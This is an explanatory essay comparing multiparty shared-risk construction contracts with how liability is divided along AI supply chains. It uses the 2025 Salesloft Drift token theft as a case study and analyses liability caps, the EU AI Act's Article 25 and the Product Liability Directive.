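# Shared-risk construction contracts as a model for accountability in AI supply chains

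## Who does what in an AI service, and what construction does differently

In a shared-risk construction contract, the owner, designers and builders of a project all sign a single agreement to divide the project's gains and losses in agreed shares. The usual arrangement is a chain of separate two-party agreements, in which a loss tends to start an argument over who was at fault. Companies that sell services built on artificial intelligence (AI) work in similar chains. One firm trains the model, another supplies the software that connects it to the outside world, a third sells the finished service, and the data often belong to someone else. Whether a shared-risk contract would suit these companies depends on who does what in an AI service and how much each party can know about the others.

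### Four parties to one booking

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task over several steps. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's digital regulator, divides an agent into the model, written instructions, a memory and tools. The tools are connections that let the agent search, update databases or make payments. An agent also has controls, such as a requirement for human approval, and a log of what it did.

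For example, a travel agency might have a booking assistant on its website. A customer gives the assistant access to her calendar and asks it to get her to a conference in Lisbon and home by Friday evening. The assistant sends the request to a language model run by another company, along with a list of available tools. The model returns text, in this case an instruction to look up the calendar. The assistant calls a calendar connector, which comes from a third company, and sends the entries back to the model. The model returns the next instruction, and the loop continues until the assistant has paid for a flight. Burgess (2026) describes the same loop in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* and notes that the model keeps no memory between calls. The assistant therefore has to resend its description of the situation each time, including any mistakes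 in it.

Four parties are involved in the booking. The model provider trains the language model and offers it to others. The tool provider supplies the connector. The deployer, here the travel agency, puts the assembled system to use. The resource owner is the customer, whose calendar and payment account the agent may use. Real supply chains often include more parties, such as the platform companies and app developers that IMDA places between the model and the deployer. One company can also fill several roles.

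| Party | Can see | Can change | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained the model, and the model's known weaknesses | The model and the terms of access | The model, with tools of its own choosing |
| Tool provider | The requests that reach its software, and its replies | The connector and the access it allows | The connector, against sample requests |
| Deployer | Its own instructions and logs, and its customers' complaints | The instructions, the approval steps, the choice of suppliers | The whole service from outside, in the versions running that day |
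| Resource owner | Her own calendar, and the bookings that turn up in it | The permissions she gives | Little beyond checking the result |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It found that OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. Most developers lack that combination of control and visibility. Nearly all the agents relied on one of three model families (GPT, Claude or Gemini), and most of the firms selling them had to pay another company for access to the model. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build their own agents, but neither HubSpot nor the business fully controls or sees what the other contributes. Every company in the index had only limited control over what happens with outside tools.

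Testing is uneven in the same way. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 of them. They worked from public documents, so some firms may have done more testing than they published, but a deployer choosing a supplier often has little other information.

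A model provider could not close the gap alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal article on the European Union's AI Act, points out that the provider is well placed to deal with some hazards, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data, which it can limit more reliably than a hundred customers each building their own filter. Other hazards arise only when somebody connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting, and testing the model by itself will not reveal them.

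### Why responsibility comes apart

Suppose the assistant books a flight for the wrong day. The connector returned the conference time without a time zone, the model treated it as local time in its next instruction, and the travel agency had not told the assistant to show the customer the dates before paying. Each firm can reasonably say that its own part worked as described.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why a firm that uses an AI system may not know of a risk its suppliers built in. A supplier may know of the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know of it either. Or the risk may lie in the way the parts interact and appear only in use, as with the missing time zone. A contract can help when a supplier withholds what it knows. Interaction faults are harder to address because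 somebody has to run the parts together before anyone has anything to report.

Writers on accountability have long called this the "many hands" problem. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argued that AI services make the problem worse because the contributors are separate organisations, each of which keeps control of its own component and supplies it as a running service. They called the result the accountability horizon, the point in the chain beyond which a party cannot see. A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies those deal with, but it may have no way to find out who is involved beyond them. The chain can also differ from one run to the next, since the output of one component may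 determine which service receives the data afterwards.

Assessing the risks of an AI service properly requires knowing both how the supplier built the model and how people will use the service. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party knows enough about both.

Two-party contracts do little to help companies see further along the supply chain. The travel agency has one agreement with the model provider and another with the connector firm, but those two have none with each other, so neither has promised to warn the other. Small customers usually get standard terms they can't negotiate. Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers use such terms to disclaim liability for what happens through their services while keeping the right to change or withdraw those services at will. It is also hard to pass information back up the chain. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in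 AI supply chains*, a paper for British policymakers, notes that the company facing the customer may lack the power or access to fix a fault, and needs a way to report it to the supplier who can. In one of Brown's examples, a hospital has a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer, and the tool's maker bought the voice recognition from another company. If the dictation came out garbled, the hospital could complain to the tool's maker, but it would have no contract with the voice recognition company.

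Burgess, by contrast, thinks responsibility is quite easy to find and lies downstream, with whoever accepts a service. They choose to rely on it, usually under terms that put the use at their own risk, and they could have lined up a second supplier. So the travel agency is responsible for its agent, and the customer is responsible for having used the agency. This rule is clear and gives deployers a reason to choose carefully. But a second supplier helps much less with a fault that nobody can see than with a service that stops working. Burgess also concedes that when parts with different owners recombine for every request, it may be impossible to trace a decision to any particular person.

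*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the allocation of responsibility in AI supply chains as an open research problem. As a minimum condition for solving it, the paper requires records that show who controlled which part of the work, what evidence was available, and when somebody could have stepped in.

### The chain as mapped in 2026

Earlier maps of the AI industry mostly covered one platform or one family of models. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published a much wider one in November 2026. They started from 36 large model providers, searched the web month by month for news of their partnerships, deals and investments, and had a language model extract each relationship between two organisations that the pages described. More than 13,000 documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026, yielded about 9,700 organisations. Stricter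 filtering, which removed names that appeared fewer than three times, left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. (A pair that turns up in several months counts again for each month.)

The network has many firms at its edges and few at its centre. The top tenth of firms hold about 80 per cent of established ties between companies, and nearly 85 per cent of those that concern models. Counting only supply relationships, OpenAI has 852 organisations two steps downstream and Anthropic has 924. Cobbe and colleagues put the limit of what a firm can see at roughly two steps. Some customers reach a model through an intermediary. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, licenses OpenAI's models from Microsoft.

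Cen and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen links in their map by hand. Forty-five were correct on every point, four led to sources they could not check, and one listed a settled deal as a proposal. The links are therefore mostly real, and the map's gaps are a bigger worry. Private deals leave no public document, and the searches were in English. The searches also began with the model providers, so the map covers the small deployers and toolmakers at the far end of the supply chain less thoroughly. Each link has a type, a direction and a one-sentence description, which sometimes gives terms such as the size of an investment. But the descriptions are based mostly on news reports, press releases and company blogs, not on the contracts themselves, so they are a poor guide to who would pay if something went wrong.

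For a shared contract, the concentration matters more than the size, because a single service would need only a handful of the 4,520 organisations to sign. But one of them would usually have to be a provider with hundreds of other customers, and it is not obvious why such a company would tie its profit to how well one customer does.

### The same trouble on a building site

A large building has an owner who pays for it, a designer, a main builder, and subcontractors who do specialist work such as cladding or wiring. Conventionally, the owner signs one contract with the designer and another with the builder, and the builder signs one with each subcontractor. When a wall leaks, the builder blames the drawings, the designer blames the workmanship, and the subcontractor blames the builder's instructions, because whoever admits a fault first is likely to pay for it.

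The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower in London is an extreme example of this. The project put combustible cladding on a block of flats in 2015–16, and 72 people died when the building burned in 2017. *Grenfell Tower firms accused of merry-go-round of buck passing* (Morby, 2020) reports that Richard Millett, the public inquiry's chief lawyer, said at the opening of its second phase that every organisation critically involved had tried to shift the blame, except the local council's building control department. According to Archinect's *Final report into Grenfell Tower fire*, the inquiry later found that the architect, the main contractor and the cladding subcontractor either misunderstood their obligations or paid them little attention. Inside Housing's *What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry report said about the key players* reports that the main contractor, Rydon, relied "entirely" on the cladding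 subcontractor to point out errors in the design.

Rydon's reliance on specialists is the part of the Grenfell case that most resembles an AI service, where a deployer may also assume that a specialist supplier will point out problems. The case does not prove that a different contract would have saved anyone. Rydon's team was inexperienced, and sharing losses would not have fixed that by itself. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry also blamed the government, the makers of the materials and those who certified them, none of whom would normally sign a project contract.

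Construction firms have tried several alternatives to the chain of separate contracts. Partnering keeps those contracts and adds a charter of common aims, but no party shares another's losses. An alliance replaces the chain with a single multiparty contract, in which the owner, designers and main builders agree to make the main decisions jointly, share gains and losses by a formula, and, with narrow exceptions, not sue each other. Integrated project delivery (IPD) is a similar American arrangement, and its parties usually sign before design starts. *Applications of Blockchain for the Governance of Integrated Project Delivery* (2022) describes IPD as a departure from ordinary practice because the signatories pool project resources, share decisions, and share financial risk and reward.

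Under two-party contracts, what a firm pays for a mistake depends on whether its customer or supplier can show that the firm broke their agreement. A multiparty contract with pooled liability instead requires each signatory to pay its agreed share of the cost, regardless of who made the mistake.

### Whether sharing losses makes people careful

Pooled liability is meant to encourage people who share a loss to work to prevent it, look for faults and report them. But they may take less care, because others will pay most of the bill. Simple arithmetic shows why either could happen.

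In the connector firm's case, suppose the missing time zone would cost the companies together £100,000 in refunds and rebookings, and that thorough testing beforehand would cost the firm £30,000. Under a two-party contract, the firm expects to pay £100,000 multiplied by the chance that somebody traces the fault and claims successfully. If that is nearly certain, testing is cheaper. In a pool where the firm bears a quarter of any loss, the fault costs it only £25,000, so it skips the test, and sharing has made it careless. But if a claim would succeed only one time in five, the firm expects to pay only £20,000 under the two-party contract, and it skips the test there too.

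More generally, let *L* be the loss, *p* the chance that a firm at fault would have to pay it under a two-party contract, and *s* the firm's share in a pool. The firm compares the cost of taking care with *pL* under the two-party contract and with *sL* in the pool, so pooling strengthens its reason to be careful when *s* is larger than *p* and weakens it when *s* is smaller. Disclaimers, liability caps and the accountability horizon all reduce what a firm expects to pay under a two-party contract, which is probably the best argument for trying a pool in AI. A pool also gives the other signatories a reason to check the connector, because they now bear part of the loss.

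A pooled contract can weaken a firm's reason to prevent a fault but strengthen its reason to report one. Suppose the fault has already cost £100,000 and will cost another £100,000 unless someone reports it. Under two-party contracts, with a one-in-five chance of a successful claim, the connector firm can expect to pay £40,000 if it stays silent, but is almost certain to pay the first £100,000 if it reports the fault. With a quarter share in a pool, it would pay £50,000 if it stays silent and £25,000 if it reports. These figures are invented and leave out reputation, professional duty and the hope of future work, all of which matter to real firms.

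People tend to use the word "liability" for three separate matters: who pays the victim, who bears the loss among the parties, and who has reason to report a fault. The law decides whom the customer who missed her conference can claim her money back from, largely regardless of what the firms have agreed among themselves. Her travel agency may refund her in full and then recover all, some or none of the money from its suppliers. A pool changes how the firms divide that loss, but it need not change what she receives. Reporting may depend on one engineer at the connector firm who notices the missing time zone in a log and knows how the firm treats people who bring bad news. An insurer could pay the customer promptly and the companies could agree on how to split the cost, and that engineer might still see no advantage in mentioning the fault.

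## The Salesloft Drift data theft of August 2025

In August 2025, hundreds of companies suffered a failure broadly similar to the invented case of the missed conference in Lisbon. An attacker stole access credentials held by Drift, an AI chat product, and used them to copy data from the accounts of businesses that had installed it.

Drift is a chatbot that businesses put on their websites so that visitors can contact them. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many businesses connected Drift to Salesforce, the cloud service where they kept their customer records. To do this, a business gave Drift an OAuth token, a string of characters that lets a program access an account on another service without a password. Anyone who held the token could do whatever the business had allowed Drift to do, and Drift's cloud systems held the tokens of many businesses.

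### Five months unnoticed

Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and posted a summary of the findings in its *Trust Center*, the web page for its security notices. The intrusion began on March 22, 2025. Between March and June, an intruder used Salesloft's credentials to enter its account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, and copied code and secret keys. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. In September 2025, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and the final summary does not include an explanation either.

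*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written by investigators at Google's threat intelligence group and Google-owned Mandiant, reports that the thief used the tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. The thief then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Not all of them had necessarily lost data, because the thief may not have used every token in Drift's systems.

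Salesloft detected the problem on August 20 and, together with Salesforce, cancelled every Drift token for Salesforce that day. According to its *Security Advisories*, Salesforce announced on August 27 that it had disabled the connection to Drift, and a day later that it had disabled the connections to all Salesloft products. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16. Mandiant finished its work at the end of September.

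The language model does not seem to have been at fault. Neither Salesloft nor Google's investigators mention any error by the chatbot, and the thief did not need to use it, because the tokens gave direct access to the Salesforce accounts. Tokens from an ordinary web form with the same permissions would have worked just as well.

The case is still relevant to AI agents, because an agent can do little without access to other systems. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that hire a specialist to build agents, warns that agents often need wider and more sensitive access than ordinary business software does. A company that supplies connected agents to many customers may hold a large number of credentials for their systems, as Salesloft did.

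### What each company could have prevented

Salesloft, the tool provider, had the best chance of preventing the theft. Its list of repairs gives some idea of what had been missing. With Mandiant's help, the company replaced secret keys found in its code, stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub, improved its logs and cut staff privileges to the minimum. Cory Michal, security chief at the security company AppOmni, criticised Salesloft's earlier practices in ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months*, pointing to how long the exposure had lasted.

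Published accounts do not suggest that Salesloft knew about the intruder before August 20, so a promise not to blame the company would not have produced an earlier warning. An outside check on how Salesloft stored its keys might have. Each customer had some reason to want such a check, but would have had to pay for all of it while sharing the benefit with hundreds of others.

Salesforce ran the platform that held most of the stolen data. It said the theft did not come from a weakness in its core platform, and Larsen and colleagues agreed. The thief's requests carried valid tokens but came from internet addresses that Drift did not use. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a published list of addresses, and that they should treat a login from anywhere else as suspect. A rule that refused Drift's tokens from any other address would probably have stopped most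 of the theft. In February 2025 Salesforce had warned that user accounts without protections such as address restrictions were at risk. It had pointed customers to the settings but left each customer to act on the warning. Once Salesforce knew of the theft, it could cut Drift off from every customer at once, which no single customer could do.

The deployers were the businesses that had put Drift on their websites. They were usually resource owners too, because the Salesforce accounts were theirs. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published an unusually detailed report. The thief entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12, spent several days working out what was there, and on August 17 copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. The thief then deleted the record of the export, but Cloudflare reconstructed the events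 from other logs.

Cloudflare never asked customers to send passwords or keys in support messages, but some had done so. When it searched the stolen text, it found 104 keys to its own services. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It advised other companies to take three precautions, any of which a deployer could have taken before August: give outside software as little access as possible, restrict the addresses from which that software can log in, and watch for large exports of data.

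The risk to customers' data depended heavily on how the deployer had set up Drift. Another security company, Sophos (2025), used Drift but faced much less risk because it had never connected it directly to Salesforce. Secureworks, which Sophos owns, had stopped using Drift in April 2025.

The deployers' own customers, whose details sat in the stolen records, had the least control. They had not chosen Drift and had no agreement with Salesloft. The Record reported that the thief reached names, business email addresses, phone numbers and the text of some support cases at the security firm Zscaler. An alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, adds that some affected companies reported that passwords and system configurations were exposed. Customers could have prevented that part of the harm by keeping passwords out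 of support messages, but otherwise they depended on somebody telling them quickly what the thief had taken.

### How the warning travelled

Salesloft and Salesforce had to notify the deployers, who then had to notify their own customers. Salesloft posted a notice when it cancelled the tokens on August 20, but Cloudflare had no indication then that the notice concerned its own data. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on August 23, six days after the export. Cloudflare told its affected customers on September 2, after spending much of the intervening time finding out which customers' secrets were in the stolen text. Customers who had pasted keys into support messages therefore learned of the danger 16 days after the thief obtained the keys.

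Salesloft also wrongly said in its early notices that the problem did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a related product, and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. They now advised every Drift customer to treat any token connected to Drift as compromised. The search software company Elastic had received no notice that the theft affected it, but it investigated anyway and found one exposed email account.

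A contract can require a supplier to report a breach within a day or two, but that period usually starts when the supplier discovers the breach. Salesloft could not have told Elastic on August 20 about a problem nobody had found yet. This is an example of the difficulty Reed and colleagues describe, where a supplier does not know of the risk in its own product.

Deployers had to ask for information as well as wait for it. Sophos asked those of its data-handling suppliers that had links to Drift whether the theft had affected them. Salesforce and 6sense, a marketing data company, confirmed that it had not. A third, Eloqua, had not answered when Sophos published its advisory. The number of suppliers also keeps growing. In the first half of 2026, Salesloft announced three more companies that would handle data for its services, including Drift.

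### What the victims lost

None of the companies named here has published a figure for its losses. Cloudflare had its support records exposed and spent more than a week searching, replacing keys and rebuilding its connections to outside software. Salesloft lost the use of Drift for 11 days. For part of that time its main product was also disconnected from Salesforce, although Mandiant found only limited snooping in that product and no theft. In March 2026 Salesloft announced that it would gradually retire Drift in favour of a partner's product. It presented the move as part of a new partnership, so it is unclear whether the theft was a reason.

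According to Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won't Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025), Salesforce told customers in October 2025 that it would not pay a hacking group that was threatening to publish data from the Drift incident.

Cloudflare apologised to its customers and accepted responsibility for its choice of tools. Burgess would likewise place responsibility with the firm that decided to rely on the service. But even when a deployer accepts responsibility towards its customers, how much of the cost it can pass back to its supplier depends on their contract.

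### A million-dollar loss under a $30,000 cap

Contracts for software services tend to limit the supplier's liability through a few standard clauses. In a disclaimer, the supplier states what it does not promise, such as a service free of faults. An exclusion clause excludes liability for whole kinds of loss, most often "indirect" or "consequential" ones such as lost business. A liability cap limits liability for the rest. According to Mayer Brown, the parties to contracts for building AI agents usually waive indirect losses and cap the rest based on the fees paid, with exceptions and higher "super caps" for certain kinds of harm.

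Suppose a software company pays $30,000 a year for a chat agent, and its contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. A thief uses the agent's credentials to copy the company's support records. The company spends $200,000 on investigators, $150,000 on staff time and new keys, and $100,000 on lawyers and letters to customers. Some customers leave, which costs it another $550,000. It has lost $1 million. (The figures and terms are invented and do not describe Salesloft's agreements.)

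If the contract excludes lost business, the company can claim at most $450,000, even when the supplier was plainly at fault. The cap lowers that amount much further.

| Limit on the supplier's liability | Company recovers | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees | $30,000 | $970,000 |
| Super cap of five years' fees | $150,000 | $850,000 |
| No cap, but lost business excluded | $450,000 | $550,000 |

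The company would need a cap of 15 times its annual fees to recover all of its direct costs. A supplier would have good reason to refuse. If the same theft hit 700 customers, each paying $30,000 a year, a cap of one year's fees would limit the supplier's total bill to $21 million. The super cap would raise the bill to $105 million, and with no cap it could reach $315 million. A medium-sized software company might well go bankrupt before it had paid, so a customer with a high cap could recover less than the cap allows.

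The cap also weakens the supplier's reason to spend on security. In the formula from the previous section, a firm at fault expects to pay *pL*, the loss multiplied by the chance it has to pay. With a cap *C*, it expects to pay only *p* times the smaller of *L* and *C*. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a theft that hits all 700 customers, and assumes that every claim would succeed. It then expects to pay $2.1 million, while its customers' expected losses are $70 million. Going by the contract alone, it has no reason to spend $3 million on preventing the theft. Its reputation may give it a reason, since customers can leave, but only once they know something went wrong.

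An indemnity covers claims by people outside the contract. If the company's customers sue it and settle for $400,000, a suitable indemnity would oblige the supplier to cover that sum. Software suppliers have traditionally indemnified customers against claims that their product infringes a copyright or patent, but Mayer Brown notes that these indemnities may not cover an agent that breaks a law or mishandles personal data. The firm describes AI providers' indemnities as typically narrow and heavily conditioned. A deployer can therefore promise its customers more protection than its suppliers give it, in which case it pays the difference itself or insures against it.

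### What buyers ask for in 2026

Mayer Brown's guide suggests that each party should generally bear the risk of the decisions it has the right and the practical ability to make. If the specialist chooses the tools and sets up the agents, the buyer will expect it to take responsibility for the result. If the buyer insists on a particular AI provider against the specialist's advice, the specialist will ask not to be held liable for failures that result. A possible compromise is a list of approved tools, with a contract term stating how liability changes if the specialist uses another tool without permission.

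This rule is sensible but hard to apply to the Drift case, where decisions by several parties affected the size of the loss. Salesloft controlled the token storage. Each deployer decided how much access its own token gave, and its customers decided what to type into support messages. Salesforce offered the deployers optional protective settings. The rule provides no way to divide the loss among these parties. Mayer Brown admits that the principle will often be hard to apply, because many causes of failure are not completely within any one party's control.

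The guide is more useful on evidence. It recommends that the buyer have a right to the agent's logs, tool-use records, model versions and test results, lasting for some time after the contract ends. Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft because it had logs from its own Salesforce account. It had no comparable access to Salesloft's systems, where the intruder had been since March. The guide's terms would also give suppliers a reason to report failures early. A supplier that misses a target because something it depended on failed should be excused only if it reports the failure promptly, limits the damage where it reasonably can, and investigates whether the failure caused the miss.

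Some of the pricing Mayer Brown describes is close to the shared-risk contracts used in construction. The buyer and the specialist can agree a target budget, split any savings, and lower the specialist's rates once the work goes over the target. They can also share the benefits of a better result. In one example, each second cut from a business process is worth $100 a month to the buyer, who pays half of that to the specialist for an agreed period.

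These arrangements share the cost and results of a project between two firms. They do not pool the losses from a data theft, which the guide leaves to caps and indemnities, and they do not bind the model provider or the makers of other tools. The guide assumes that the buyer signs separate contracts with those companies. Because it is a law firm's advice about what to negotiate, it contains little about what buyers actually get, especially small firms that have to accept standard terms. Even when the buyer is large, neither side can estimate the risk well. Mayer Brown expects that arguments over liability may determine the structure of the whole deal until the market settles on standard terms.

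### In court

People outside these contracts can still sue. In October 2025, a proposed class action in a federal court in Georgia named Salesloft and AppFolio, which sells software to the property industry, as defendants (Caulder, 2025, *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*). The suit concerns more than 72,000 people who had done business with property companies that were AppFolio's customers. Only AppFolio dealt directly with Salesloft. Some legal systems apply joint and several liability, which would let these people claim the whole loss from either defendant and leave the two companies to argue about the split.

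A much larger group of lawsuits concerns other thefts from Salesforce customers in 2025, in which the attackers tricked employees into letting them in. In December 2025, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which decides whether to bring similar federal lawsuits together before one judge, refused to combine 41 suits against several companies (*Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer*, 2025). It reasoned that each case would depend on how one company's employees and procedures had failed. Most of the complaints did not mention Salesforce. The panel did combine the suits against the credit agency TransUnion, which all arose from a single breach. The order does not mention Drift, but on the panel's reasoning, lawsuits over Drift might be easier to combine, because one intrusion at one supplier led to all the thefts.

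A judge combined thirteen of the suits against Salesforce itself into a single case in January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). The Northern District of California's page for the case, *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*, lists a motion Salesforce filed on May 22, 2026 to dismiss the combined complaint, with a hearing scheduled for October 29.

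A platform cannot count on winning at that stage. Thieves had earlier taken data from at least 165 organisations that used Snowflake, a cloud data company. The consumers who sued argued that Snowflake's clients could have prevented the theft by turning on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that a federal court in Montana let the case continue in October 2025. The court ruled only that the consumers had standing, meaning a sufficient stake to sue, and left open whether a platform is responsible when its customers never switched on protections.

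## What the law already shares out along the AI supply chain

Companies in an AI supply chain can negotiate most of the terms between them, but the law fixes some. In the European Union, two laws from 2024 do this most directly. The AI Act requires the maker of certain AI systems to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical help. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, lets an injured person claim the whole loss from any one of the firms responsible, whatever those firms have agreed among themselves.

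### When a customer becomes the provider

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, these are AI products and safety components that other EU product laws already regulate, and systems meant for one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. The Act calls the firm that develops such a system its "provider". The provider builds the whole system, often on a model that another company trained.

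Another firm can take over the provider's duties, perhaps without meaning to. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the supply-chain rules, lists three ways this happens: the firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A college that used a general-purpose chatbot to decide which applicants to admit would probably become a provider by changing the chatbot's purpose. If a firm only adds its name, it can agree with the original provider to allocate the duties differently. Article 25(1) does not mention such agreements in the other two cases.

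The original provider then has to help the new one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, specified that this means providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The rule partly overcomes suppliers' commercial secrecy.

But Article 25(2) exempts the original provider from helping if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could say so in its standard terms. The college would then have a provider's duties without any right under Article 25(2) to the documents it needs to meet them.

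### An agreement with every supplier

Article 25(4) covers anyone who supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must specify in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that offer a tool or component, such as a calendar connector, to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are offering a general-purpose AI model.

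Article 25(4) requires an agreement about compliance but does not settle who pays if something goes wrong. It follows the familiar pattern of two-party contracts, but its wording does not seem to stop the provider and all its suppliers from signing one document, so a multiparty contract could probably meet the requirement too.

The same paragraph allows the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. It does not appear to have published any by December 2026. Model clauses exist for public authorities that buy AI. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include a full version for high-risk systems, a lighter one for other systems, and a commentary. But the Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) open with a warning that they are a working document, not an official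 position. They are written for a public body facing its supplier, one step down the chain from the agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 25 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then will generally stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. The July amendments added fines for breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4).

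Even then, many agents will fall outside the high-risk categories. An agent that books a flight to Lisbon does not obviously belong to any of them, so the travel agency and its suppliers could continue as before.

### Who answers to an injured person

The Product Liability Directive starts sooner and applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. (The published text said "after 9 December", which the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed to "after 8 December".) The previous directive, from 1985, still covers products that reached the market earlier.

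Article 4 makes software a product, and the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) apply this whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers and are liable without fault, so a claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

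Proving even that much about an AI system could be very hard. Under Article 10(4), a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The recitals' examples include a claimant who would otherwise have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The company can still try to rebut the presumption.

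Under Article 8(1)(b), the maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective and was added to it within the main manufacturer's control. "Control" includes agreeing to a connection that somebody else makes, but not merely making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands. The maker of an assistant would therefore be liable for a calendar connector it supplied with the product, but probably not for one the customer found and plugged in. The customer might still have a claim against the connector's maker. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, as most large model providers are, its importer or authorised representative is also liable.

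The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

When several firms are liable for the same damage, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable. A third party's contribution does not reduce what the firms owe. If a hacker exploits a security flaw that made the product defective, the manufacturer cannot subtract the hacker's share.

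### Losses the Directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under Article 5, although another person or an insurer may sometimes claim in their place. Article 6 allows compensation only for death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

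That rules out most of the harm described so far. The businesses hit by the Drift theft could not have claimed under the Directive, because they are companies. Their customers could not have claimed for the copied data either, since the recitals distinguish a leak from destruction or corruption. The traveller who missed her conference could not have claimed because she lost only money. All of them would have to rely on contracts, data protection law or other national rules, which the Directive leaves in place. The Directive could apply to an agent that controls a heating system or advises on medicines, because its errors could injure someone.

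Each member state also has to pass the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the 9 December deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn, so more states have probably finished since. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person will generally have to start from the old national rules, under which it is less certain that software counts as a product.

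Some national differences will remain afterwards. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence and Germany will mostly keep it. This difference could decide a case about an AI agent that fails in a way nobody has seen before.

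### One injury, three firms

Suppose a company sells an app that tells people which medicines to take and how much. The app uses a large provider's language model and a small firm's connector, which fetches the prescriptions. The connector drops the unit from a dose, the model fills in the wrong one, and the app displays the result without checking it. A user takes far too much and spends weeks in hospital. A court finds the app, the model and the connector all defective, and her compensation comes to €200,000.

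She has never heard of the connector firm, so she sues the app company, which pays her the full €200,000. Article 14 then lets the company seek contributions from the other two firms under national law, a step known as recourse. A court might assign 40 per cent of the loss to the app company, 25 per cent to the model provider and 35 per cent to the connector firm, but the companies' contracts can change that split.

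| Terms between the firms | User receives | App company bears | Model provider bears | Connector firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the court's shares apply | €200,000 | €80,000 | €50,000 | €70,000 |
| App company waives recourse against the connector firm | €200,000 | €150,000 | €50,000 | €0 |
| Model provider's liability capped at €20,000 | €200,000 | €110,000 | €20,000 | €70,000 |
| Pool with agreed shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent | €200,000 | €100,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 |

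(The figures are invented, and the row with the cap assumes that national law lets a cap limit recourse.)

The user's €200,000 never changes, because Article 15 prevents any contract from limiting or excluding liability towards the injured person. National law can't limit it either, for example by setting a financial ceiling. The caps that limit what business customers can claim from software suppliers therefore don't reduce what she can claim.

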